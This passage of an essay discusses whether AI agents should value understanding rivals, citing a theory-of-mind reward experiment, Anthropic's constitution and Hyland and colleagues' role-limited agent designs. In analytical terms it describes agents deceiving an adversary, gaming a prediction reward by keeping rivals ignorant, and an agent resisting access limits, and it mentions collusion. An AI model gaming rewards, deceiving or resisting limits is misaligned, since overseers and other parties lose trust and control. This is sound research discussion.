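Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a reward for something closer to understanding. Their agents earn more the better they predict what all the agents believe:

reward = task reward − *λ* × (average error in predicting beliefs)

The number *λ* sets how much the predictions matter. In the test, two good agents and one adversary move around a space with two landmarks, one of which is the target. The good agents try to stay near the target and keep the adversary away from it. They receive a clue about which landmark is the target, while the adversary has to work it out from their movements.

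| Beliefs that agents predict | Good agents' score | Adversary's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.89 | −15.32 |
| All agents form their own beliefs about the target | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| The good agents also earn a reward for predicting others' beliefs | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| The adversary also earns a reward for predicting others' beliefs | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Whichever side received the reward did better, and the other side did worse. The good agents sometimes swapped landmarks, and the adversary moved to a landmark more decisively. Oguntola and colleagues call the results preliminary. They come from one simple task with five training runs per condition, and the table has no condition in which both sides received the reward.

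The adversary's gain is direct evidence for the objection that understanding others also helps agents manipulate and exploit them. The good agents' gain supports this objection too, since their job was partly to mislead the adversary. Deception is built into this task, so the experiment cannot show how the reward would affect agents who benefit from telling each other the truth.

The task also has no rival models in the sense relevant to the design claim. All the agents reason about the same questions, such as which landmark is the target, and the designers train the agents' beliefs towards the right answers. An agent has to predict what another knows, but never has to interpret an unfamiliar account of how the world works.

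A reward for accurate prediction is also a proxy, and agents can raise their score on it in ways the designers did not intend. Oguntola and colleagues hoped that agents would learn to make others' beliefs predictable by observing them or communicating with them. But the beliefs of someone who has no information are also easy to predict, so an agent could earn the reward by keeping a rival ignorant.

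If agents could choose whom to deal with, the same reward might make them avoid strangers. The editor's estimates of her two referees' standards have variances of 3.33 for the specialist and 0.20 for the generalist. A reward for accuracy favours time with the generalist, whom she can already predict. A reward for improvement would favour the specialist instead, because a consultation that adds 0.25 to the precision of her estimate cuts the variance by 1.52 for the specialist but by only 0.01 for the generalist. Oguntola and colleagues' reward averages over all the agents, so their agents couldn't benefit from ignoring one of them, but averaging over every agent would be impractical in a large network.

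Even if a well-chosen intrinsic reward helped, that would not show that a trained agent has to value understanding. During training, the reward can lead an agent to try a strategy whose benefits come late. Once the agent learns that the strategy also helps with its task, the task reward may be enough to keep the agent using it. Experimenters could test this by removing the intrinsic reward halfway through training and checking whether agents keep studying their rivals.

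### Writing the value down

Developers of language models can also describe the behaviour they want in words. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be willing to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms that people who hold them would recognise and endorse. This comes close to asking for understanding without agreement. Developers can test for this understanding by asking people who hold a view if they can tell Claude's statement of it from one of their own.

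This instruction is narrower than the design claim because it concerns how Claude presents people's views when a conversation calls for them. An agent could follow it perfectly yet never seek out a rival's evidence, and could treat another AI agent's model of the world as noise. A written instruction also matters only as far as training makes the model follow it.

A written specification has an advantage over a numerical reward because it can state what the understanding is for. This matters because someone who can state a view as its holders would is also well placed to win their trust and mislead them. Anthropic's constitution pairs its request for such understanding with rules against deceiving and manipulating people, which would be hard to express in a formula for prediction error.

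### Designing the group instead

A group can use its rivals' evidence even if not every member wants to understand them. If builders gave all ten captains a bonus big enough to make each one study the forecaster, the group would spend 30 points on knowledge worth 6.5. If one captain were appointed to study him and report to the rest, the group would spend 3.

Hyland and colleagues argue for building systems from deliberately limited agents with specialised roles. Builders would specify what each agent may observe, which tools it may use, what it must report and how others can verify its output. The argument rests partly on an analogy with firms, markets and scientific communities, which accomplish things no member could do alone. One agent could interpret unfamiliar models, and another could check its interpretations.

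Limits on each agent also address the worry about manipulation. Hyland and colleagues recommend that no agent in a company's system should have access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication all at once. An agent that valued understanding others for its own sake would have a reason to resist such limits, since private data would improve that understanding.

If a group has only one interpreter and it misreads the forecaster, all ten captains make the same mistake. With two interpreters, the group would give up 6 points in total, still less than the 6.5 it could gain, but the second would help little if both were copies of one model and shared the same misreading. Hyland and colleagues also warn that institutions for artificial agents would have familiar problems, such as collusion, manipulated reputations, and attacks in which one participant poses as many.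 An agent that coordinates all the others could become so powerful that the group would in effect be a single agent again. They suggest using several independent coordinators that check one another.

Builders can arrange all this only among agents they control. When one company's purchasing agent negotiates with another company's sales agent, there may be no appointed interpreter and no common reward, and neither builder decides what the other's agent reports. An agent's own disposition to find out how the other agent models the world would then matter much more.
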